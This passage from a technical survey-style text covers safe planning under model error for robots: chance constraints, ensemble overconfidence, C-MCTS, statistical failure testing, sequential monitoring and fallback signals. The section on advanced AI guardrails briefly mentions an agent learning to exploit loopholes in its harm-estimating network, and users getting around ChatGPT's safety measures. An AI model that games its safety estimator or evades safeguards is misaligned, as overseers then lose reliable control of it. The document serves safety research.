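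A planner can also keep one predicted average and variance but drop the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. It then plans for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that the builder considers possible. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, use the set of all distributions with a given average and variance. For a straight wall and a permitted failure probability ε, the average position must stay at least

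√((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations

from the wall. At ε = 1%, this is 9.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a bell curve. The worst distribution puts 1% of outcomes 9.9 standard deviations toward the wall and all the others slightly on the far side of the average. That resembles a robot that drives normally until a wheel catches a joint in the floor.

The constraint applies at each step, so limiting the failure probability over the whole run requires a much larger margin. Splitting a 1% limit evenly over 60 steps requires a margin of 77 standard deviations at each step. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, the robot would have to stay 77 cm from the shelf, compared with 3.6 cm under a bell curve. The extra distance protects against distributions that aren't bell-shaped, but not against errors in the average or variance, both of which come from the learned model.

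### Staying where the data are

Nakka and colleagues partly deal with this by making the learned variance depend on how well the recordings cover the planned states and actions. The data determine the variance where coverage is good. With no coverage, the variance returns to a default that the builder chose, so that default sets how cautious the planner is about unfamiliar places.

A stricter option is to forbid unfamiliar places. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a safety filter that keeps a robot where its model is reliable. The filter measures reliability with a separate ensemble of predictors attached to a single model.

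Such a filter checks states that the model predicted, and these can look more familiar than the real ones. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that one family of models predicted futures that moved toward the training data and away from the futures that the same actions really produced. A plan could therefore pass a familiarity check because the model mispredicted where it would lead. It seems safer to also check the robot's actual state and proposed action before each step.

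### How C-MCTS treats uncertain predictions

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for cases where an accurate simulator is available but too slow to use while the robot is moving. Before deployment, the accurate simulator generates training runs at various levels of caution. An ensemble of networks, called the safety critic, learns from these runs to predict the total future cost of each action. During deployment, Monte Carlo tree search uses a fast, crude simulator to look for reward, and the critic removes branches that it predicts will exceed the cost limit.

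In the gridworld test, an agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without entering unsafe squares. In eight squares at the top, wind pushed the agent down one square with probability 0.3. This probability was 0.25 in the accurate simulator, and the crude simulator had no wind. Over 100 episodes, C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe square. A comparison planner, CC-MCP, estimated costs with the crude simulator. It used both routes and exceeded the limit, despite having about 2,000 times as many search iterations.

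This is good evidence for keeping cost estimates separate from a crude planning model, but weak evidence of robustness to errors in the accurate simulator, because the permitted cost was zero. Any clearly positive wind probability would have ruled out the top route, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.3 could not affect the choice. If the limit had allowed a 28% risk and the route had required one windy move, the critic would have estimated the risk at 25% and accepted a real risk of 30%.

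The second test did introduce error into the critic's training. A rover collected rocks and could check their quality with a sensor that became less reliable with distance. The limit applied to the number of sensor readings, so breaking it meant measuring too often, not causing damage. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic in simulators that overrated the sensor, by up to 11.7 percentage points in one case and 32.5 in the other. The agent broke the limit with the larger error and was safer with the smaller one. Relying on an accurate simulator to train the critic therefore moves the problem of model error to an earlier stage but does not remove it.

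#### A threshold that works backwards

The critic's networks give an average prediction and a standard deviation for each action. C-MCTS ignores the prediction if the standard deviation is above a threshold, σ_max. It removes an action only if it has a trusted prediction above the limit, so an action with an ignored prediction stays in the search.

This table applies the rule to four made-up actions with a cost limit of 1. The last column shows a more cautious rule, which requires the average plus two standard deviations to be within the limit.

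| Predicted cost | Standard deviation | σ_max = 0.1 | σ_max = 0.5 | Average plus two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1.6 | 0.08 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| 1.6 | 0.3 | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Keep | Keep | Remove |

A low σ_max disables most of the protection. In the rover task, averaged over 100 runs, the agent exceeded its cost limit at σ_max = 0.1 and met it at 0.5, so lowering the threshold to be careful would have made the planner less safe. Even at 0.5, the planner can choose an action about which the networks disagree completely.

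*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a later planner, SPOWL, that doesn't leave uncertain actions open in this way. SPOWL trains a cautious policy alongside the model and looks for plans with at least as much predicted reward as that policy and no more predicted cost. If the first action of the resulting plan fails the same comparison, the agent takes the policy's action instead. This limit is relative to the policy, so it adapts as the policy improves but doesn't bound the failure rate. Both sides of the comparison also come from the same learned model, so a search can still pass it by exploiting the model's errors.

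### When the whole ensemble is wrong

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), disagreement within an ensemble is a proxy for what the model has not learned, and planners typically use the largest standard deviation among the members as the penalty. This works if the members make different mistakes where data are missing.

The networks in an ensemble may all make the same error. Suppose no recording shows the robot crossing the loading-bay ramp when it is wet. Five networks trained on those recordings extend the dry-ramp pattern and predict a collision risk of about 0.2%, with a standard deviation between networks of 0.05 percentage points. The real risk is 20%. Adding a penalty of ten standard deviations raises the estimate only to 0.7%, so the plan still passes a 1% limit. More networks trained on the same recordings would not help. If the networks share an error b and also have individual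 errors with standard deviation s, the typical error of one network is √(b² + s²), but their disagreement measures only s.

Two audits of a published simulator for legged robots measured how large this problem can be. The simulator's ensemble has five output branches that share 89% of their parameters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that, even one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the disagreement between the branches implied, so the typical error was about 13 times larger than it should have been.

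Training five separate networks helped, but *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that such an ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2 over 100 steps. A band that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained 15%.

Part of the problem was that the simulator gave all five branches the same average state after each step of a rollout, which erased the differences that had built up between them. When each branch continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Hewing and colleagues proposed this remedy for persistent errors.

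Disagreement can be useful for ranking predictions from more to less reliable, but its usefulness also depends on the data. *The Intervention Gap* measured the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error in an ensemble of five models. The correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 for random actions, where a reliable ranking would have been most useful. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

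Ensembles trained only briefly raise another problem. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) trained three extra predictors to study an existing model, using about 5% of that model's training steps and 21% of its episodes. Their errors on held-out data were more than twice the original's. Disagreement among such predictors partly reflects their own lack of training, so it may be weak evidence about the model the planner uses.

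A builder can correct the scale of the disagreement by measuring the ratio of real error to disagreement on held-out runs, separately for each number of steps ahead, and multiplying the disagreement by that ratio. Of the corrections that *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested, only this one brought all its estimates into the acceptable range, and only for the published version of the model. On a model that had never seen the test episodes, it succeeded in 17 of 36 cases. A conformal margin based on the same ratio would at least have a stated coverage for similar runs.

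### What caution costs

A cautious planner does not attempt some tasks, does others more slowly, and sometimes finds no acceptable plan. In CAP's two larger simulated tasks, a weight of 10 often kept the agent from learning to earn reward.

Caution can also increase the real risk. If the robot avoids an unfamiliar aisle with a true risk of 0.3% and takes a familiar one with a risk of 0.9%, the penalty has tripled its failure rate. The robot also never collects the data that would show the unfamiliar aisle to be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles this by requiring each new policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertain territory while still meeting the safety limit in every sampled model, and it ends exploration once no policy can do both.

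Some caution brings no benefit. On the rover task with eight rocks, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 search iterations, while CC-MCP earned 9.8 with about a million. CC-MCP stayed further below the cost limit on average but broke it more often, because its cost estimates were noisy. A builder should reduce noise in the cost estimates before adjusting any penalty.

#### Choosing the degree of caution

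No theorem gives a practical value for κ, so the builder has to find one in trials. It is safest to start with the most cautious setting and relax it in steps decided beforehand. At each step, the robot makes a fixed number of real deliveries under supervision, and the builder stops at the first setting that fails the test. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the test can be 299 attempted deliveries without a collision, as in the earlier re-test. The results might look like this:

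| Penalty weight | Tasks refused | Collisions in 299 attempts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 0 | Passes, so try 2 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 | Passes, so try 1 |
| 1 | 7% | 2 | Stop and use 2 |

The order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure, so the chance of approving any setting that exceeds the limit is at most 5%, however many settings are on the list. As with re-testing plans, this bound no longer holds if the builder repeats a failed test. The table also has to include the refusals, because a clean record on easy deliveries is weak evidence about difficult ones.

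### Bounding harm from advanced AI

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI systems far more general than a delivery robot. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the evidence, and nobody knows which member is right. If the committee acts only when its most pessimistic member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too.

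In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to enter an aisle and has five theories about the floor:

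| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 0.2% |
| Dusty | 25% | 0.5% |
| Polished | 10% | 3% |
| Wet | 4% | 10% |
| Oily | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 1.5%, which would pass a 2% limit. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and reports 3%. With α = 0.02, it also keeps "wet" and reports 10%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all five and reports 60%.

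Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is at least the true harm probability at every step. The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the probability stays above that level, it also stays above α, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.

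This approach can succeed where an ensemble fails. Two theories that make the same predictions for dry ramps but different ones for wet ramps fit the dry recordings equally well, so those recordings never rule out the more dangerous theory. A trained ensemble may contain only networks that extend the dry pattern to wet ramps. But the guardrail has to start with the right theory on its list, because a hazard that nobody included has a starting probability of zero.

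The guarantee requires extreme caution. If "wet" is true and started at 4%, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.002, which means the planner must also consider "oily" and its 60%. Bengio and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which an agent "died" if its reward exceeded a threshold. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, but when α was near one it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes worse, with both more deaths and less reward.

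The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm in most cases, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The limit also applied to each action separately, and an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk of death each has a 93% chance of dying.

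Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles, including how to compute the probabilities of theories about a complex world. A neural network would have to approximate these probabilities, and the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in that network, which would again be model exploitation, this time of the risk estimate.

#### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) place such guardrails in a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance for powerful systems, since users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures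 within a day of its release despite months of evaluation.

Critics reply that the guarantee applies only to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs will apply at best to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal logic of the onboard software but not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality.

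*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as it contains nothing false. A model of the warehouse could, for example, include an upper bound of 1% on the chance of slipping toward a shelf per move, without an exact value. The five-cell route then has a failure probability of at most 4.9%, a bound that also holds on the polished floor, where the true figure is 3.9%.

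Making the planner more cautious answers the objection when the uncertain quantity is one that the model includes and someone can bound. It helps much less when people might step out from behind shelves and the model has no people in it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, but meeting that requirement is the hard part.

The response also proposes monitoring the system for departures from the model, with a simpler controller ready to take over, and verifying only short periods at a time. It cites a table-tennis robot whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Losing points in table tennis does little harm, though, and a monitor may detect an unmodelled hazard too late to avoid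 it.

The largest attempt to build such systems has since changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directs. It had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version of the workflow, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists that part as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier AI was improving faster than expected and would probably supply many of the needed capabilities anyway.

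The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from May 2026, describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents would use to produce formally verified products. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. He chose information technology because results come faster there, and did not cite the objection about world models. Still, a firewall's rules are written down exactly, so a proof about its software depends much less on a model of the physical world. ARIA still names energy-grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible applications, and for those someone will have to show that the model is good enough.

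## Counting failures in trials and in operation

A builder can count how often the real system fails instead of arguing about whether the model is good enough. The count reflects the combined effect of sampling error, selection, model error and missing hazards, because each of them leads to extra failures. However, checking a strict bound this way takes more runs than most projects can carry out.

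### Fixing the terms before the first run

The builder should write down, before the test starts, what counts as a failure, the population of tasks and the software version. If the warehouse robot brushes a plastic curtain on its 212th delivery, a team without a written definition of contact can decide that touching the curtain wasn't a failure.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives a formal version of this step for road vehicle testing from ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving. Each hazardous behaviour needs its own test. The tester chooses a benchmark for acceptable risk and uses it to set the amount of driving and a pass-or-fail rule. For automatic emergency braking, the hazardous behaviour is braking without cause, and the benchmark is how often human drivers cause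 rear-end collisions.

The test tasks should come from the same mix as real work, and the builder should again report any refusals next to the failures.

The result applies only to the version that ran. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo approves releases. Each approval covers a specified configuration of hardware and software for a specified use. If the warehouse robot gets new planning software after 200 clean deliveries, the count goes back to zero unless the builder can show that the change doesn't affect collisions.

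A simulator can replace some real runs, but not if it is the planner's own model. Wang and colleagues point out that evidence from a simulated evaluation depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test. If the two learned from the same recordings, they may both miss the same hazard.

### What a count can establish

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, combines the upper confidence limit used earlier for rollouts with a matching lower limit, the rate at which so many failures would be just as unlikely. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For one failure in 100 runs, the two ends solve

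(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 2.5%, which gives p = 5.4%, and

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 2.5%, which gives p = 0.03%.

Moss and colleagues reported one failure in 100 runs on one benchmark. That result is therefore compatible with a failure rate more than five times their 1% target. The common approximation of two standard errors either side of the observed rate would give a range from −1% to 3%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that this approximation is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1.

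| Failures | Runs | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The observed failure rate is 1% in every row, but no row confirms a 1% bound. To confirm a bound, the system has to fail less often in the test than the bound allows.

If there are no failures in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). The limit is 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50, and it first falls below 1% after 299, as in the re-test of a plan. Confirming a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or 82 years for one robot that makes 100 deliveries a day. OpenAI uses the same arithmetic when it replays recorded conversations to estimate how often its language models misbehave. With 100,000 samples,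 it has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if the true rate is about 0.003%.

Ordinary robot tests are much too small for this. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one leading team runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation. Even if no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8% for the hardware tests and 1.5% for the simulated ones. The survey also describes a method that combines paired real and simulated trials. It saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the two kinds of result are closely correlated, and none when they are unrelated.

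All these figures assume independent runs, but *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Suppose one robot in 20 has a faulty sensor and hits something in 20% of its deliveries, while the others never hit anything. The failure rate across the fleet is then 1%. If the builder tests 10 robots with 30 deliveries each, there is a 60% chance that none of them is faulty, in which case the test records no collisions. If the builder instead tests 300 robots with one delivery each, the chance of recording no collisions is 5%.

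### Estimating rare failures in simulation

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that if the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters. Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then gives each simulated failure a weight:

weight = probability of the run under the original settings ÷ probability under the altered settings.

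The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of runs, is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability.

Suppose a robot passes five cells beside a shelf and has a 0.01% chance of slipping into the shelf at each. The failure probability is 0.05%, and ordinary simulation needs about 200,000 runs to estimate it with a standard error one tenth as large. If the tester raises the chance of a slip to 10% per cell, 41% of the runs end in a collision, and each collision is counted with a weight between 0.0010 and 0.0015. About 150 runs then give the same precision.

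The method can fail badly if the altered simulator leaves the probability of one kind of failure unchanged. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the robot also drops a parcel in 0.05% of runs, and the tester does not alter that probability. The true failure probability is now 0.1%, but 150 runs have a 93% chance of including no dropped parcel, in which case the estimate stays near 0.05%. If one run does include a drop, the estimate jumps to about 1.2%, so it is correct on average but almost never close to the true value.

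Subset simulation doesn't require choosing the altered settings by hand. It splits the failure into stages, such as coming within 50 cm of a shelf, then within 20 cm, then touching it. If each stage has a 10% chance given the one before, the failure probability is 0.1%, even though no stage is rare once the one before has happened. *From Research to Practice* (2026), which reviewed such methods with people who test automated vehicles, reports that these testers already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

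#### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without trying to estimate their rate. It trains a second program to disturb the system, and rewards it for causing a failure with disturbances that are as probable as possible. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a commercial truck's planner. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in the car's perceived position.

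None of 2,000 ordinary simulations ended in a collision, but 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing did. A second method, which repeatedly retrains a generator on the most dangerous disturbances found so far, produced 9 collisions in 300 runs, using disturbances that were more probable and more varied than those from adaptive stress testing. Neither result is a failure rate for the truck, because both methods select the disturbances. By the rule of three, the ordinary simulations give an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate, at 95% confidence, for this scenario and noise model.

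Warner and colleagues drew a new bell-curve error at each step instead of measuring the noise. They treated the size of these errors as the worst that the sensor's specification allows, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This argument is weaker if real errors persist, because a steady error of one metre can mislead a planner more than larger errors that cancel out. Katz and colleagues mention errors correlated over time in the bearings that aircraft get from transponder signals.

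All of these methods find failures, or estimate failure rates, in the tester's simulator. If the simulator's slip rate is wrong, importance sampling gives a very precise but wrong estimate of the true failure rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tries to reduce this error by adjusting how often simulated human drivers make each type of mistake until the mix of crashes matches real crash statistics. No such statistics exist for a new kind of warehouse robot.

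### Checking the count while it grows

Once the robot is in service, the operator wants to know as soon as possible if the failure rate has risen. If the operator repeats an ordinary 5% test after every delivery and raises an alarm the first time it rejects the 1% bound, there will be too many false alarms, because each test is another chance for bad luck to cause a rejection. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false alarm within 300 deliveries is about 16%, and over a long enough period a false alarm is certain.

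Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared pairs of robot policies and showed that a standard test rerun after each result exceeded its intended 5% error rate, while tests designed for repeated looks stayed within it. When the difference was large, the latter tests also needed fewer trials than the researchers had run. They distinguished success rates of 56% and 92% after 17 to 23 of the 50 trials per policy. For rates of 59% and 68%, 100 trials were too few for any of these tests to distinguish the policies.

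#### A worked sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific rates. To tell 3% from 1%, the operator starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each delivery:

- after a failure, multiply by 0.03/0.01 = 3;
- after a clean delivery, multiply by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98.

With a 5% error rate in both directions, the operator concludes that the failure rate is 3% when the ratio reaches 19, and 1% when the ratio falls to 1/19. Three failures in the first 20 deliveries are enough to raise an alarm.

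A failure adds 1.099 to the logarithm of the ratio and a clean delivery subtracts 0.0204, so at a true failure rate of 3% the logarithm rises by an average of 0.0132 per delivery. The test raises the alarm when the logarithm reaches ln 19 = 2.94, but 5% of tests end at the wrong limit, so the average rise over a whole test is 2.65. The test therefore takes about 200 deliveries on average, including about six failures. At a true rate of 1%, it takes about 290 deliveries on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 520.

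A decision for 1% shows that a failure rate of 3% is implausible, but not that the rate is as low as 1%. The test can reach this decision after 145 deliveries without a failure, when the upper limit on the failure rate is still 2%. A robot with a true rate of 1.8% would pass about half the time.

#### Monitoring without an end date

An operator who wants to monitor indefinitely can drop the lower limit and raise an alarm only when the ratio reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the robot runs. Statisticians call tests with this property anytime-valid. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the property to define a sequential test.

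This is because, at a true rate of 1%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each delivery multiplies it on average by 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the general form of this result, Ville's inequality, as the basis for continuous monitoring. If the true rate is below 1%, the ratio shrinks on average and false alarms are even rarer.

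This freedom makes the test less sensitive. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), an ordinary test on 100 observations detects a real difference 91% of the time, compared with 79% for a sequential test of this kind.

After a long run with few failures, the test takes longer to detect a rise in the failure rate. After 1,000 deliveries at a 1% failure rate, the logarithm of the ratio has fallen to about −9. If someone then polishes the floor and the rate rises to 4%, the alarm takes about 500 deliveries on average, compared with about 120 for a new test. The operator can shorten this delay by starting a new test every month and dividing the 5% among the year's 12 tests. The limit for each test then rises to 240, and detection takes about 225 deliveries if the change comes at the start of a month.

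Monitoring the model is often quicker than monitoring the failures. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that raise an alarm when a system's observed behaviour no longer fits its probabilistic model, or any model in a chosen set. For the warehouse robot, the same kind of ratio can compare slip rates of 0.6% and 1.6% per move. On the polished floor it reaches 20 after about 520 moves, or just nine deliveries. But this works only for errors that appear in the log, so the operator still has to count collisions. Alarms that must stop a run under way are a separate problem, because they have to come before the failure.

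### Feeding real outcomes back into the margin

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that ConstrainedZero applied to its own estimates, can use real outcomes as Gibbs and Candès intended. Suppose the planner keeps a margin around each path, and a miss is a delivery in which the real path leaves the margin. The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − a of the recorded deviations. After each delivery, the builder updates a:

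new a = old a + γ(α − miss),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a, which widens the margin.

The long-run guarantee holds because a stays within fixed limits. If a falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no miss can happen, so a can never drop below −γ. By the same reasoning it can't rise above 1 + γ. The upward and downward steps must therefore nearly cancel, and over T deliveries the share of misses differs from α by at most

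(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT),

where a₁ is the starting value. With a 1% target, a start at 1% and γ = 0.005, this is 199/T. After 1,000 deliveries, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 21%. It takes about 19,900 deliveries to bring the limit down to 2%.

Misses can also come in long streaks. Suppose new wheels keep the robot closer to its path than in any recorded run, and it makes 10,000 deliveries without a miss. Then a rises from 1% to 51%, and the margin shrinks to about the median recorded deviation. If someone then polishes the floor and the robot strays further than in any recorded run, each miss lowers a by 0.495 points, so the robot misses about 100 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The miss rate over all deliveries is still about 1%, as guaranteed.

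A builder can prevent this by keeping a at or below α. With these settings, any stretch of T deliveries then contains at most αT + 3 misses, by the same cancelling argument. The drawback is that the margin never shrinks below its original size, even when the robot improves.

Both versions rely on the robot staying put when the margin is infinite. With a 1% target, it takes 99 deliveries without a miss to offset each miss, and some of those 99 may be deliveries the robot refused to make.

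Gibbs and Candès judged their method on share prices by its average coverage over 500 trading days, in which a week of poor coverage would barely show. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, but these bounds limit the coverage error only if the error distribution is smooth enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors to adapt faster and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

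### Predictions compared with field results

The most detailed recent comparison is a study of language models, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI researchers had a new model generate replies in old conversations, counted each type of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any usage data.

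When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions had the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by about 10. If a planner's estimates had errors of that size, its estimated failure rate would have to be at most 0.67% to keep the true rate within a 1% bound given the typical error, and at most 0.1% given the worst.

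Carmakers publish less data on failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that field monitoring shows BMW's Personal Pilot L3 operating "within the expected norms". To check that, an outsider would need the predicted failure rate, the number of failures and the distance driven.

Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) says that data from service confirm the company's predictions. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo predicts collision rates per million miles for each level of severity before a release, but they give no numerical targets. Waymo's published figures instead compare its cars with human drivers. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the exact confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is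 accurate. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the benchmark, but it doesn't test Waymo's predictions.

Aviation has the longest experience with a deployed planner of this kind, ACAS X. It warns pilots of possible collisions and chooses avoidance manoeuvres using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues report that its developers flew 279 scripted encounters during development, which is too few to confirm even a 1% bound. The developers used these flights to correct the simulator and relied on simulation for the failure rates. A nine-month trial on ordinary flights across the United States then showed that the alert logic and tracking needed further changes. In service, the system broadcasts a report each time it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so regulators can keep looking for problems without waiting for a collision.

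## Detecting trouble during a run and falling back

Counting failures reveals a problem only after the robot has hit things. Preventing a collision requires a monitor that detects trouble during the delivery and a safer behaviour that takes over in time.

### What to watch while the plan runs

The most direct signal is the distance between the robot's predicted and observed positions. On the polished floor, for example, repeated slips show that the model's slip rate is too low. But the signal covers only errors that have already happened and that the sensors can measure, so a person behind a shelf doesn't affect it until they step out.

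*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this deviation to decide when to replan. The robot follows its old plan until the deviation exceeds a tolerance, which shrinks when recent deviations were large or when small actions have large effects. For an arm opening a door, small actions have large effects near the hinge. On a physical arm, the method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, while replanning at every step succeeded in 34, and the method queried the model over 80% less. It was designed to save computation, so these results aren't evidence that the deviation warns of accidents. Blurred or noisy images also triggered needless replanning, even when the underlying prediction was perfect.

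*When World Models Lie* uses the same comparison to adjust how cautiously a robot acts. Its method uses recent prediction errors to set a range of plausible states, then evaluates safety at the worst state in that range.

A situation's distance from the training data can give a warning before anything goes wrong, but it misses errors in familiar situations. Disagreement within an ensemble also indicates missing data, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share.

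A jump in predicted cost at replanning suggests that the last plan relied on a mistake in the model, although the SALT study found many failures without such a jump. This signal depends on the new camera image. In one setting, *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested how well a planner's cost separates successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost scored 0.94 on the image the robot actually reached but 0.54 on the model's prediction of that image, so the useful score is available only after the robot has acted.

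A separately trained network can also estimate the chance of staying safe. Of the five signals, only this one might reveal a plan that passed its risk test by luck. Such a plan usually unfolds as predicted until an event included in the model as a possibility, such as a slip toward a shelf, ends the run.

| Signal | Causes it can reveal | Causes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and observed states differ | Wrong parameters, a changed environment | Hazards that have not yet affected a measurement, lucky estimates |
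| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar situations and actions | Errors in familiar situations, lucky estimates |
| Ensemble disagreement | Gaps in the data | Errors the networks share, lucky estimates |
| Cost jump at replanning | Plans that exploit the model's mistakes | Mistakes that the model repeats with the new image |
| Learned chance of staying safe | Dangers that resemble recorded failures, including those behind lucky estimates | Hazards missing from the recordings or invisible to the sensors |

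### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to predict from recent camera images whether a robot would be safe a set number of steps later. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars that had to stay in the right-hand lane. One design predicted safety directly from the images, while the other first forecast the future with a world model and then predicted safety from that forecast.

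Yes-or-no safety predictions became unreliable over long horizons. For the racing car, the direct network classified 27% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 steps and 54% at 180. The best forecasting version misclassified 18% and 36%. On the physical cars, both missed about 42% of unsafe cases at 90 steps.

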